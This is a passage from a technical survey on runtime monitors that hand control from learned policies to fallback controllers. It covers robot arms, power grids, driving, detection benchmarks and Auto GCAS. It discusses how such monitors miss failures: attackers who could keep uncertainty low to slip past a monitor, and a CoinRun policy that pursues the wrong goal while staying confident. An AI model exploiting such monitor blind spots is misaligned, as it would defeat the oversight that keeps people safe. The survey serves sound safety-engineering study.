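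How well novelty detection works may also depend on the task. Pensieve usually failed in new conditions, so switching whenever conditions were new was usually right. Zhang found that novelty was much less informative for the electricity network. Four standard novelty detectors recognised shifted episodes almost as well as the critics' disagreement did. A randomly chosen shifted episode scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 97% to 98% of the time with the novelty detectors and 97% to 99% of the time with the disagreement.

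However, the novelty scores barely indicated which shifted episodes would go badly. Their rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.11 with the constraint cost and slightly negative with the loss of reward. For the critics' disagreement, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.61. An unusual day is not necessarily difficult for the policy, but a monitor that measures only novelty will switch to the fallback either way.

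Zhang also tested false sensor readings from a simulated attacker, and epistemic uncertainty generally rose as the attack grew stronger. But the attacks were designed to worsen the critics' predicted returns or costs, not to keep the uncertainty low. An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to do both. Even if the monitor detected the attack, switching to the fallback might not be enough, because the fallback computes its action from the same state as the policy.

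### Risk and uncertainty on a physical robot

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a confidence estimate on a robot arm while its policy was still learning. The arm had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a slot without using too much force or touching protected areas of a motherboard.

Their monitor is a network called the evidential safety critic. For each state and proposed action, it outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, which determine two signals:

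risk = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

uncertainty = β/(ν·(α − 1))

The risk is the estimated probability of a future safety violation, with less weight on violations further ahead. The uncertainty is epistemic, and ν represents the amount of evidence behind the risk estimate. For example, if α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 when ν = 1 and 0.05 when ν = 10. Training penalizes the critic for assigning strong evidence to predictions that are far off. The critic needs only one pass through the network and took 2.6 ms on the robot, compared with 8.2 ms for a group of separately trained critics.

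The fallback controller acts if either signal reaches its threshold:

risk ≥ 0.65 or uncertainty ≥ 0.45

Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set these values for the USB task, then kept them fixed. In the example above, the action with ν = 1 would trigger the fallback even if its estimated risk were low.

The fallback controller is also a learned policy, trained on 200 recoveries that people demonstrated by remote control. Its reward was the negative of the critic's risk estimate, so the critic influences both the decision to switch and the action that follows. If the critic underestimates a danger, it may fail to trigger the fallback, and the fallback may also have learned to move towards that danger. Training limits the second risk by keeping the fallback's actions close to the demonstrations.

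Each version of the system trained on the real robot in three separate sessions of three hours. The averages were:

| Version | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 56 | 71% |
| Risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Adding the uncertainty signal to the risk signal halved the number of unsafe events, and the final policy also succeeded more often. There were few sessions, but the differences are large compared with the variation between sessions. With both signals, an unsafe event still occurred about once every 12 minutes.

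The same order held in two simulated tasks. When the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack, the number of unsafe events fell from 270 without a monitor to 234 with the risk signal alone and 154 with both signals. When it had to place a nut on a peg, the counts were 450, 360 and 310.

Shithil and Liu also tested uncertainty without risk, and report that using both signals led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events across the three tasks than uncertainty alone. Since the total with both was 479, the total with uncertainty alone must have been about 695, compared with 626 for risk alone. Uncertainty was therefore useful when added to risk, but was the weaker signal by itself. This makes sense, because a critic with plenty of evidence that an action is dangerous has low uncertainty about it, so a monitor that checks only uncertainty can let the action through.

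One experiment tested whether the critic's uncertainty reflects missing data by training the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs from a region where the USB task often fails. The critic's uncertainty in that region fell each time the amount of data increased.

### Detection under distribution shift

In a separate test, Shithil and Liu measured how well the critic classified whole runs as safe or unsafe. For the USB task, they created a distribution shift by adding distracting objects and rearranging cables.

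| Task and conditions | Unsafe runs classified correctly | Safe runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| USB, as in training | 82% | 86% |
| USB, shifted | 57% | 91% |
| Blocks, shifted | 73% | 88% |
| Nut, shifted | 48% | 83% |

Under shift, the critic detected only 57% of the unsafe USB runs. It still did better than the alternatives in the same test, such as a group of separately trained critics, which detected 43%. But the critic became less sensitive to danger under shift, which is when a confidence estimate is most needed.

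The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, rose only from 0.07 to 0.09 under shift. Someone who looked only at this average might miss this weakness and conclude that the monitor still worked well.

It is also hard to tell how much the uncertainty signal contributed to detection. Without it, the critic correctly classified 54% of the unsafe and 64% of the safe USB runs under shift. The version with the signal differed mainly in raising far fewer false alarms, but adding a second trigger to the same risk test cannot reduce alarms. The two versions must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps in their risk thresholds or in how their critics were trained.

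Shithil and Liu state that the system gives no formal guarantee against violations, because both the critic and the fallback controller learned from limited data. This fits their results. The monitor made training considerably safer, but it would not be enough on its own where a single failure is unacceptable.

### Immediate return and no return

The robot's policy regains control as soon as its proposed action passes both tests. The critic checks the policy's action at every step, ten times a second on the real robot, even while the fallback is in control. There is no dwell time, and the same thresholds apply to switching to the fallback and switching back.

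Because the test covers only the policy's next action, control can switch between the policy and the fallback controller every few steps. Shithil and Liu report repeated switching early in training and near the boundaries where failures occur, and they list better switching as future work.

In the plotted training run, the fallback intervened less often as the policy improved. After 175 minutes, the policy succeeded in 84% of attempts and took 7.6 seconds per attempt. With a conventional risk critic instead of the evidential one, the figures were 69% and 11.4 seconds. Learning thus removed some causes of the forward switches. A policy that no longer learns could keep triggering them at the same place indefinitely.

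In the electricity network, control also returns to the policy at the first step where its epistemic uncertainty is below the threshold. Zhang reports how many episodes involved the fallback but not how often control switched, so it is unclear whether it oscillated between the policy and the fallback. Setting a lower threshold for returning to the policy than for switching to the fallback would create a gap like the one between the rover's two distances, but neither experiment tried this.

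Fallback-safe MPC never switches back from the fallback controller. Its guarantee uses only the first perception failure in each run. Runs are independent, so these first failures are too, which keeps the statistics simple. If control returned to the original controller, a second failure in the same run could depend on the first, and the bound would not cover it. Sinha and colleagues leave this case to future work.

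For video streaming, Rotman and colleagues describe the switch from Pensieve to Buffer-Based but give no rule for switching back, so their results cover only the first switch. Returning control to Pensieve could matter a great deal here, because a slow connection may last only a minute of a long film.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A fixed threshold may be too loose in some conditions and too strict in others. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) adjusts the threshold during operation in simulated driving. The threshold applies to a cost for behavior such as driving close to other vehicles, not to a confidence estimate, but a designer could adjust a confidence threshold in the same way.

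Let B be the total cost allowed in a run of T steps, and C_t the cost so far. The threshold at step t is

τ_t = g · (B − C_t)/(T − t)

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or its density changes suddenly. If the predicted cost of the policy's action exceeds τ_t, the fallback chooses the action with the lowest predicted risk. The policy regains control as soon as it proposes an action that passes this check.

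Suppose B = 10, T = 100 and g = 1. The threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has incurred 8 units of cost after 50 steps, the threshold drops to 2/50 = 0.04, so the monitor becomes stricter after a risky start. If the car has incurred no cost after 90 steps, the threshold rises to 10/10 = 1, ten times its initial value. The rule keeps the total cost within the budget, provided the fallback can always find an action below the threshold, but it allows riskier actions near the end after a careful start.

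The traffic signals in g are safer in this respect because they can only tighten the threshold that the budget allows. This satisfies the rule that advice may only restrict the policy.

Across four driving tasks and four levels of changing traffic, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, but in the merging task with the most changeable traffic it fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Tomashevskiy compared the system only with the unprotected policy, not with a fixed threshold, so the experiment supports using a monitor but provides no evidence that adjusting the threshold helps.

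### Letting the learned policy act only when it should do better

In all these designs, the learned policy has control until something goes wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, instead proposed giving control to a rule-based driving policy by default. The learned policy intervenes only if the rule-based policy seems to be having difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. They wanted to benefit from a learned policy even before it was well trained.

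High confidence helps to authorise the learned policy here, so a falsely high value can cause harm. The first condition limits how often this happens, because in ordinary traffic the learned policy is not given control however confident it is. In difficult traffic, the rule-based policy may not be safe either, so handing over control puts less at risk. The benefit depends on recognising difficult traffic correctly. If the rule-based policy is wrongly judged unsafe, only the confidence estimate can keep the learned policy from taking control.

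*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a later design meant to guarantee that further training does not make the car perform worse. This would remove an important obstacle to updating a policy with data from the road, since training can otherwise make it worse. The guarantee is relative to current performance, so a car could satisfy it and still crash as often as before.

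*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) similarly compares two learned driving policies. One learns from human demonstrations. The other starts from the first and then trains to maximise reward. At each step, the system uses a predicted distribution of returns to estimate the probability that the second policy would do better in the current state. The second policy acts if this probability exceeds 1 − δ, which is 95% when δ = 0.05.

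The system falls back on the human-guided policy when in doubt, but nobody has verified that policy either. The probability also has to be right in unfamiliar situations. A predicted distribution of returns mainly describes how much outcomes vary by chance (aleatoric uncertainty), and it can be narrow and wrong where training data are missing. The second policy could then pass the 95% threshold in the situations where it has learned least.

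## Measurements of how often confidence estimates are wrong

Engineers need to know how often a confidence estimate is wrong, whether it is the sole basis for a decision or only advisory. Researchers measure these errors in several ways, and a monitor can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Calibration, ranking, alarms and timing

Calibration error is low if estimated risks match how often failures occur. For example, if a monitor estimates a 10% risk of failure for each of many runs, about 10% of those runs should end in failure.

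AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *DEEDEE* (2025), which presents a detector of changed dynamics, uses AUROC and describes it as common in this literature.

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for ranking runs by risk. If 2% of runs are unsafe and the monitor outputs a 2% risk for every run, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every run gets the same score. Conversely, if a monitor ranks every unsafe run above every safe one and an engineer divides all its scores by ten, its AUROC is still 1, but its risk estimates are now far too low.

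AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system uses only one, so researchers also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of bad cases. They measure timing with detection delay, the time from the start of a disturbance to the first alarm, and lead time, the time from that alarm to the failure. A rover that takes half a second to stop needs a lead time of at least half a second.

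Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, show how far these measures can diverge. They trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of disturbance a third of the way through each episode, and compared eight detectors. Five of them scored as follows, averaged over the disturbances:

| Detector's signal | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
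|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of learned dynamics models (PEDM) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a recent time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of familiar states | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among dynamics models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

PEDM had the best AUROC of all eight detectors and the longest delay. Only 334 steps remained after the disturbance began, and a detector that never raised an alarm was assigned a delay of 334 steps, so PEDM often gave no warning until the episode was almost over. The delay was long because PEDM's alarm threshold was the highest score in normal validation data. Scores under a disturbance were usually higher than normal scores from the same moment but stayed below this threshold for a long time.

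A detector can also have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. When an engine control became stuck, the density detector reached an AUROC of 0.919, but to catch 95% of the abnormal steps it would have raised an alarm on 51% of the normal ones.

### How much a warning, or its absence, changes the risk

Error rates do not by themselves tell an engineer how far to trust a monitor, because the answer also depends on how common failures are. Under distribution shift, Shithil and Liu's robot monitor classified 57% of unsafe runs and 91% of safe runs correctly. Assume, for illustration, that 2% of runs are unsafe. Then 10,000 runs divide up like this:

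| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 114 | 86 | 200 |
| Safe runs | 882 | 8,918 | 9,800 |

The monitor's warnings are correct in 114 of 996 cases, or about 11%. When it gives no warning, the run is still unsafe in 86 of 9,004 cases, or about 1%, compared with 2% across all runs.

At these rates, the absence of a warning multiplies the prior odds of an unsafe run by 0.43/0.91, or about 0.47, and a warning multiplies them by 0.57/0.09, or about 6.3. For the absence of a warning to reduce a 2% risk to 0.01%, a monitor with the same false-alarm rate could miss no more than about 1 in 220 unsafe runs, whereas this one misses 43%.

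The risk of failure is usually higher at the decision to return control to the policy, because something has already caused a switch to the fallback controller. If there is a 20% chance that the policy would still fail, the absence of a warning lowers that chance to about 11%.

Waiting for several readings helps only if their errors are independent. At these error rates, five independent readings without a warning would reduce a 2% risk to about 0.05%. But a monitor that misses a danger because its training data lacked anything similar will probably miss it all five times, so the readings would reduce the risk only to about 1%.

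*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) measured how often its monitor failed to predict crashes correctly in simulated highway driving. In 1,000 test episodes, the car crashed 59 times. The monitor predicted 40 of the crashes and raised 46 false alarms, so 47% of its warnings were right. Of the 914 episodes without a warning, 19 ended in a crash, a rate of 2.1% compared with 5.9% across all episodes.

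The reported recall (the share of cases classified correctly) for this task is 96.6%. This is an average weighted by how common safe and unsafe episodes are, so safe episodes carry about 94% of the weight. Recall for the crashes alone was 68%.

### Recent benchmarks of shift detection

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a larger comparison of fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. It introduces a detector that compares how well two models predict each step forwards and backwards in time. This detector had the best average AUROC, 0.958, but raised false alarms on 12.8% of normal steps at 95% detection. Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version that only predicts forwards, which did about as well and responded slightly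 sooner.

Most detectors used the 95th percentile of normal scores as their working threshold, so they raised false alarms on about 5% of normal steps. That would be far too many for most switching systems. If a system makes ten decisions a second and the false alarms are evenly spread, one occurs every two seconds. With a dwell time of a minute, the fallback controller would run about 97% of the time even when nothing was wrong. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, which would reduce this share.

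Averaging recent scores reduces random errors but adds delay. At a medium level of disturbance, averaging over 20 steps instead of using only the latest score raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Averaging would also keep the score high for a while after a disturbance ended, which would delay the switch back.

Some published scores are too high because of how researchers choose the normal cases. Many detectors' scores drift during an episode even if nothing goes wrong. If researchers compare steps after the disturbance with earlier steps from the same episode, this drift looks like successful detection. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues found that one detector had an AUROC of 0.90 by this method, but 0.54 when they compared each score with that of an undisturbed episode at the same time step. In the larger study, eight of the fifteen detectors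 appeared to find a disturbance in episodes that had none. *DEEDEE* labels steps before and after the disturbance within one episode, so its scores could contain the same error.

These benchmarks are also limited as evidence about switching. In five of the nine kinds of disturbance, including three of the four behind the 0.958 figure, the researchers altered the recorded observations after the episode ended. The policy never received the altered data, so detecting the change is not evidence that a monitor can predict failures.

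All the disturbances also last until the end of the episode. The benchmarks therefore measure how well a detector might time the forward switch, but not whether its score falls once conditions are back to normal, as the return switch requires.

### Confidence that stays high after a shift

In the video game CoinRun, a policy earns its reward by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a policy trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else during testing, the policy avoids the obstacles, runs to the end and misses the coin. It has learned to move right, which earned the same reward in training.

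Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether confidence estimates could catch this mistake. When the estimate was low, a second policy, trained with the coin in random places, chose the action for that step. They tried five estimates in 1,000 test levels, all based on the first policy's action probabilities, such as the probability of its most likely action.

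The thresholds came from training data. For example, the policy might ask for help whenever its highest action probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training, which by definition happens in 20% of training steps. In the test levels it also happened in almost exactly 20% of steps, and other percentiles matched as closely. The policy was thus about as confident after the shift as before it, although it was now pursuing the wrong goal.

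The requests for help also came at the wrong time. They were rare when the policy encountered the coin in the middle of a level and most frequent at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. A decision module using this signal would make the forward switch only after the mistake.

Help still improved the results, but little of the improvement was due to the confidence signals. Trinh and colleagues also had the policy ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. For the same total amount of help, random requests did significantly better than all five signals, probably because more of them came early in the level.

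Trinh and colleagues trained two switching rules on the test levels to find out what a good rule would look like. This would be impossible in practice, but it shows how much information each input contains. The rule that received the game's images triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and in none of the steps without it. The rule that received the policy's internal activations triggered them in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without it. It had learned to trigger requests near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the policy's network does not represent the coin at all, because the policy could always earn a reward without doing so. A white-box monitor cannot detect a danger that the network does not represent.

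### Harmless novelty and harmful familiarity

Trinh and colleagues also tried a novelty detector on the game's images and, separately, on the policy's internal activations. Both versions did better than the action probabilities and about as well as random requests. The requests based on internal activations were spread across the level and unrelated to the coin. The likely problem with the images was that a coin covers very few pixels, so a level with a misplaced coin looks almost entirely familiar.

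Delayed observations are another danger that looks familiar, and they make a controller act on out-of-date information. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. Each old observation is normal in itself, so a detector that examines one state at a time finds nothing unusual. The best of the eight detectors reached an AUROC of 0.697, and when set to catch 95% of the delayed steps, it had a false-alarm rate of 85%.

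The opposite error is to raise an alarm about something new but harmless. For example, in Zhang's electricity network, novelty scores identified unusual days but barely indicated which of them the policy would handle badly.

A detector's performance also depends on the size of the shift. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when Mittag and colleagues exaggerated the spacecraft's movements slightly, and 0.927 with the strongest exaggeration they tried. The severity a benchmark uses can therefore make a detector look good or bad, and even a small shift may make a policy fail.

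### Agreement and disagreement in ensembles

Disagreement among several models is a popular confidence estimate because it needs no examples of failure. Engineers usually train the models on random samples from one data set, so a situation missing from the data set is missing from every sample. In that situation the models may disagree, as intended, but they may also extrapolate in the same way and agree on a wrong answer.

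Direct measurements of this error are scarce, but the larger study by Mittag and colleagues contains indirect evidence. The ensemble in that study predicts the next state, and its score is the disagreement among the predictions, which it never compares with the observed next state. If an actuator fails in an otherwise familiar state, all the members can make the same wrong prediction. The ensemble's average AUROC was 0.864, with an average delay of 27 steps. A single model that measured its own prediction error did better, with an average AUROC of 0.911 and an average delay of 12 steps.

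Ensemble members can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If a robot can safely pass an obstacle on either side, three of five policies might choose left and two right. Rotman and colleagues suspected this problem in their video-streaming policies. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, propose finding the most similar familiar situation and subtracting the disagreement there from the current disagreement. If the policies split in the same way in both situations, the corrected score is near zero. They demonstrated this on a simple grid of cells. In a more complicated environment, the most similar familiar situation could be hard to identify, and a wrong match could cancel a genuine warning.

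Error rates from any of these experiments also apply only when nobody is trying to deceive the monitor. An attacker searches for inputs on which the monitor fails, so a 5% miss rate for ordinary faults puts no limit on the miss rate under attack. A separate check that uses a different sensor is harder to defeat with the same manipulation.

### Better policies can make monitors less effective

A monitor's measured miss rate can become badly wrong as engineers improve the policy, as Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a simulated car with reinforcement learning and saved its policy at five stages. An enforcing monitor, with no learned parts, used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake.

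Each policy drove in 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. To find out which crashes the monitor would have prevented, they replayed every run and allowed it to brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The crash rate of the complete vehicle is then

crashes per km = crashes per km without the monitor × (1 − share of crashes prevented)

The second and fifth policies had the lowest crash rates on their own. With extra vehicles on the road, they compared as follows:

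| | Second policy | Fifth policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes prevented by the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

On its own, the fifth policy crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. This reversal occurred in all four traffic conditions, though the increase was only about 4% in ordinary traffic.

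After further training, the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes, and the number it could not prevent per kilometre rose. The later policy must therefore have made new mistakes of a kind that the monitor handled poorly. If training had only removed the crashes that were easy to prevent, the share prevented would still have fallen, but the vehicle would have been no less safe.

Someone who assumed the monitor would be as effective with the fifth policy as with the second would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, averaged over the traffic conditions. The actual rate was 0.174. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must test the policy and monitor together each time the policy changes, which is much more work than testing them separately.

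These numbers do not transfer to real cars. The simulated car was extremely unsafe at every stage, and the experiment excluded accidents caused by unnecessary braking after false alarms. Terrosi and colleagues offer it as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their monitor checked for obstacles instead of estimating confidence, but the same problem arises with a confidence monitor if the policy changes after engineers measure the monitor's error rates. This happens when a system retrains the policy while the fallback is in control.

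### Conformal calibration and exchangeability

Conformal calibration is one remedy for a badly chosen threshold, and Sinha and colleagues used it to limit missed alarms. Suppose engineers have recorded the monitor's score in 99 failures, and they set the alarm to go off at any score at or above the lowest of these. If a new failure is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the resulting 100. The monitor misses the new failure only if the new score is the lowest of all, which has a probability of at most 1/100.

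This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the probability of a set of cases does not depend on the order in which they occur. A change of conditions after calibration can break it, and in a switching system it can also fail for other reasons:

- Engineers retrain the policy. In the driving experiment, the fifth policy's crashes were evidently not exchangeable with the second policy's.
- Engineers treat successive time steps as separate cases, although each action affects the next state and many scores drift during an episode.
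- The fallback controller acts, and leaves the plant in states that never occurred in the calibration runs.

Even with exchangeability, the bound applies only to the average miss rate over all failures. If 1% of failures are of one kind, a monitor could miss every failure of that kind and still meet a 1% limit.

### Acting on the bound of an interval

A monitor can also output a range for the risk instead of a single number, and the decision module can act on the more cautious end. SMARLA does this with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each estimate the probability of a safety violation. The forest bases its prediction on which groups of states the policy has visited so far in the episode. Zolfagharian and colleagues group states with similar Q-values, which are the policy's estimates of the return that would follow each available action.

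If the m trees have an average estimate of p and a standard deviation of σ, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · σ/√m

For example, with p = 0.45, σ = 0.3 and m = 100, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.51. A rule that triggers when the upper bound reaches 0.5 raises an alarm, while a rule that uses the average or the lower bound does not.

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared the two ends of the interval in three simulated tasks, with 1,000 episodes each. The lead time is the average number of steps between the warning and the violation:

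| Task | Lead time, upper bound | Lead time, lower bound | False alarms, upper bound | False alarms, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 104.5 | 83.4 | 11 | 0 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 74.2 | 50.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Highway driving | 3.1 | 3.0 | 46 | 38 |

In the first two tasks, the monitor predicted every violation, and using the upper bound gave earlier warnings but also caused a few false alarms. On the highway, using it made little difference, and the monitor missed 19 of 59 crashes. The warnings came about three steps before a crash on average, and sometimes only one step before.

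Part of this limit comes from the formula. With 400 trees instead of 100, the upper bound in the example would fall to 0.48 and the alarm would not go off, even though the monitor would have no new data. The interval measures how precisely the trees' average is known, not how likely the whole forest is to be wrong. All the trees are trained on the same recorded episodes, so they can make the same mistake, as the members of any other ensemble can.

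SMARLA also ignores groups of states that were missing from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues found few of these in their tests and considered stopping the system when one appears, which would be safer under distribution shift. The forest's input also records every group visited since the episode began, so a dangerous state still affects the estimate long after the plant has left it. A monitor that decides when to return control would therefore need to give more weight to the present situation.

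### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A system with a safety proof could estimate whether the proof's assumptions still hold, instead of how well the policy will perform. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles using sonar. Their verification assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that the learned components measure distances within a certain error.

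The proof relies on different assumptions in different situations. If the vehicle detects no obstacle, the proof holds only if the detector has not missed one, and the accuracy of obstacle distances is irrelevant. If the vehicle does detect an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and its measured distance accurate. (The formula that Ruchkin and colleagues print swaps the assumptions about missed and false detections, but their explanation is clear.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids unnecessary alarms.

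The system then has to combine the separate confidence values. Suppose four assumptions matter and each holds with a probability of 95%. If they fail independently, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they always fail together, for example because murky water affects every sonar reading, that probability is 95%. If no two fail at the same time, it is 80%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore plan to model the dependencies instead of just multiplying the confidence values.

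The combined value is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because a vehicle can remain safe after an assumption fails. The bound holds only if engineers have listed every relevant assumption and each separate estimate is well calibrated. Both conditions are hard to meet, because the vehicle cannot observe the true distance to an obstacle and must infer its own measurement error. Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan without experimental results. The method could help switching systems by warning of failures in the enforcing monitor's own sensors and models, which an estimate of the policy's confidence would not cover.

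### Choosing a switching rule on simulated trouble

Engineers can also test the switching decisions directly, rather than the accuracy of the signal behind them. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) studies rules that hand control to an expert policy and later take it back. The rule must work with an unfamiliar expert on unfamiliar tasks, so engineers cannot tune it under the real conditions. Its score is the reward earned minus a penalty for every step in which the expert acts.

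Engineers test candidate switching rules on the original training tasks and keep the one that scores best. In these tests, the fully trained policy stands in for the expert, and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, stands in for the policy in difficulty.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods of producing rules in 19 environments, testing more than 2,600 rules. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a reference rule trained directly under the test conditions. The researchers attribute this gap to the simplicity of the rules, not to the rehearsal. For the rehearsal, engineers must know roughly how badly the policy will perform in the new conditions so that they can weaken the substitute by a suitable amount. The rehearsal also imitates a policy that lacks skill, so it might not reveal a failure like the one in CoinRun, where the policy was skilful and confident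 but had learned the wrong goal.

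## Evidence from fielded and hardware-tested systems

A design that works in simulation can fail on a real machine, where wheels slip, sensors are noisy and messages arrive late. The delivery robot's one-step check, for example, passed thousands of simulated runs and then failed on the physical robot. If a system works in the field, its sensors are good enough, its checks finish in time and its users tolerate it.

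A field record is much weaker evidence of how often a rare failure would occur. The U.S. Air Force reports that in its tests, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 560 recoveries, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,670. A field record also cannot show what would have happened without the monitor, because each flight happens only once.

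Most of the evidence comes from six systems. A pilot flies the aircraft in the first two, and the other four contain a learned component.

| System | What enforces | What only advises | What decides on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner ground-proximity warning | Nothing | The warning | No return is needed, because the pilots keep control |
| Auto GCAS | The predicted flight path compared with the terrain | The prompt to the pilot | The system, once the aircraft is on a safe trajectory |
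| Collins Aerospace taxiing system | The distance from the centre line, as measured by the most confident of three monitors | The confidence monitor for the neural network | An automatic contingency manager, using the network's confidence |
| Data-centre cooling | Safety limits set by the operators | The confidence estimate for each candidate action | The operators, who choose the control mode |
| Rotary pendulum | The pendulum's position and speed, and a check for late outputs | Nothing | The monitor, once the pendulum is close to upright |
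| Corridor rover | Distances measured by laser | Nothing | The monitor for speed limits, and a person after a stop |

### Warning a pilot and taking control

A ground-proximity system warns an airliner's crew when they are too close to the ground, but they may ignore it. Auto GCAS also steers the aircraft out of danger (FliegerWeb, *Auto-GCAS für F-35*). Engineers designed both systems by conventional methods, and a person rather than a learned policy flies the aircraft. The systems are still relevant here because a pilot, like a learned policy, is usually capable but cannot be proven to always act safely.

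Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from GPS and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, it starts a recovery at the last instant when it can still avoid the ground. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, states in *Auto GCAS* that the pull-up is at 5 g.

The system triggers late because its design priorities place "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so an earlier trigger would interrupt many manoeuvres that were under control. A warning can come sooner because a false warning is less disruptive than a false takeover. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* reports that the F-35 version first prompts the pilot and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. A late trigger also leaves little room for errors in the position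 or the map, so the system depends heavily on the assumption that its monitor receives the true state.

*Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that the system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe trajectory. Because this condition does not depend on the pilot's state, a pilot who was still unconscious would get control back, and the system might soon have to recover the aircraft again. This did not happen in the May 2016 incident because the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

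### Counting the aircraft saved

In the most recent dated official count, from November 2022, the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety told Cremedas that 15 people were alive because of Auto GCAS. Cremedas lists 11 F-16s saved since 2014 and three F-22 incidents that the Safety Center also counts. AFRL's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, which agrees with the Safety Center's total if AFRL left out the three F-22s. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, also without a date.

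The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) described the F-16 version of Auto GCAS as being expanded and upgraded. The Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The F-22 incidents show how hard it is to count saves. The Safety Center counts all three as saves, whereas Lockheed Martin counts only one. The EurAsian Times attributes the disagreement to differences in the available data and between software versions. It describes one F-22 dive in which the system took control at 4,520 feet above the sea, with the aircraft flying at 800 miles per hour and its nose 42 degrees down. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

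If the F-22 was travelling in the direction of its nose, it was losing about 785 feet of altitude per second. The same recovery, started two seconds later, would still have narrowly cleared the water. Whether the system saved the aircraft therefore depends on whether the pilot would have reacted within about two seconds, which the flight data do not show.

AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Investigators cannot confirm that figure from the number of saves alone, even if nobody disputes that number. They would also need the number of crashes the system failed to prevent to calculate a success rate, and the number of unnecessary recoveries to judge its drawbacks.

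### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, built a demonstration in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway or taxiway, and the steering follows this estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains how the design keeps the aircraft on the runway when the network is wrong. The learned component is a perception network, as in the taxiing simulation of Sinha and colleagues, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

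Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance independently of the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
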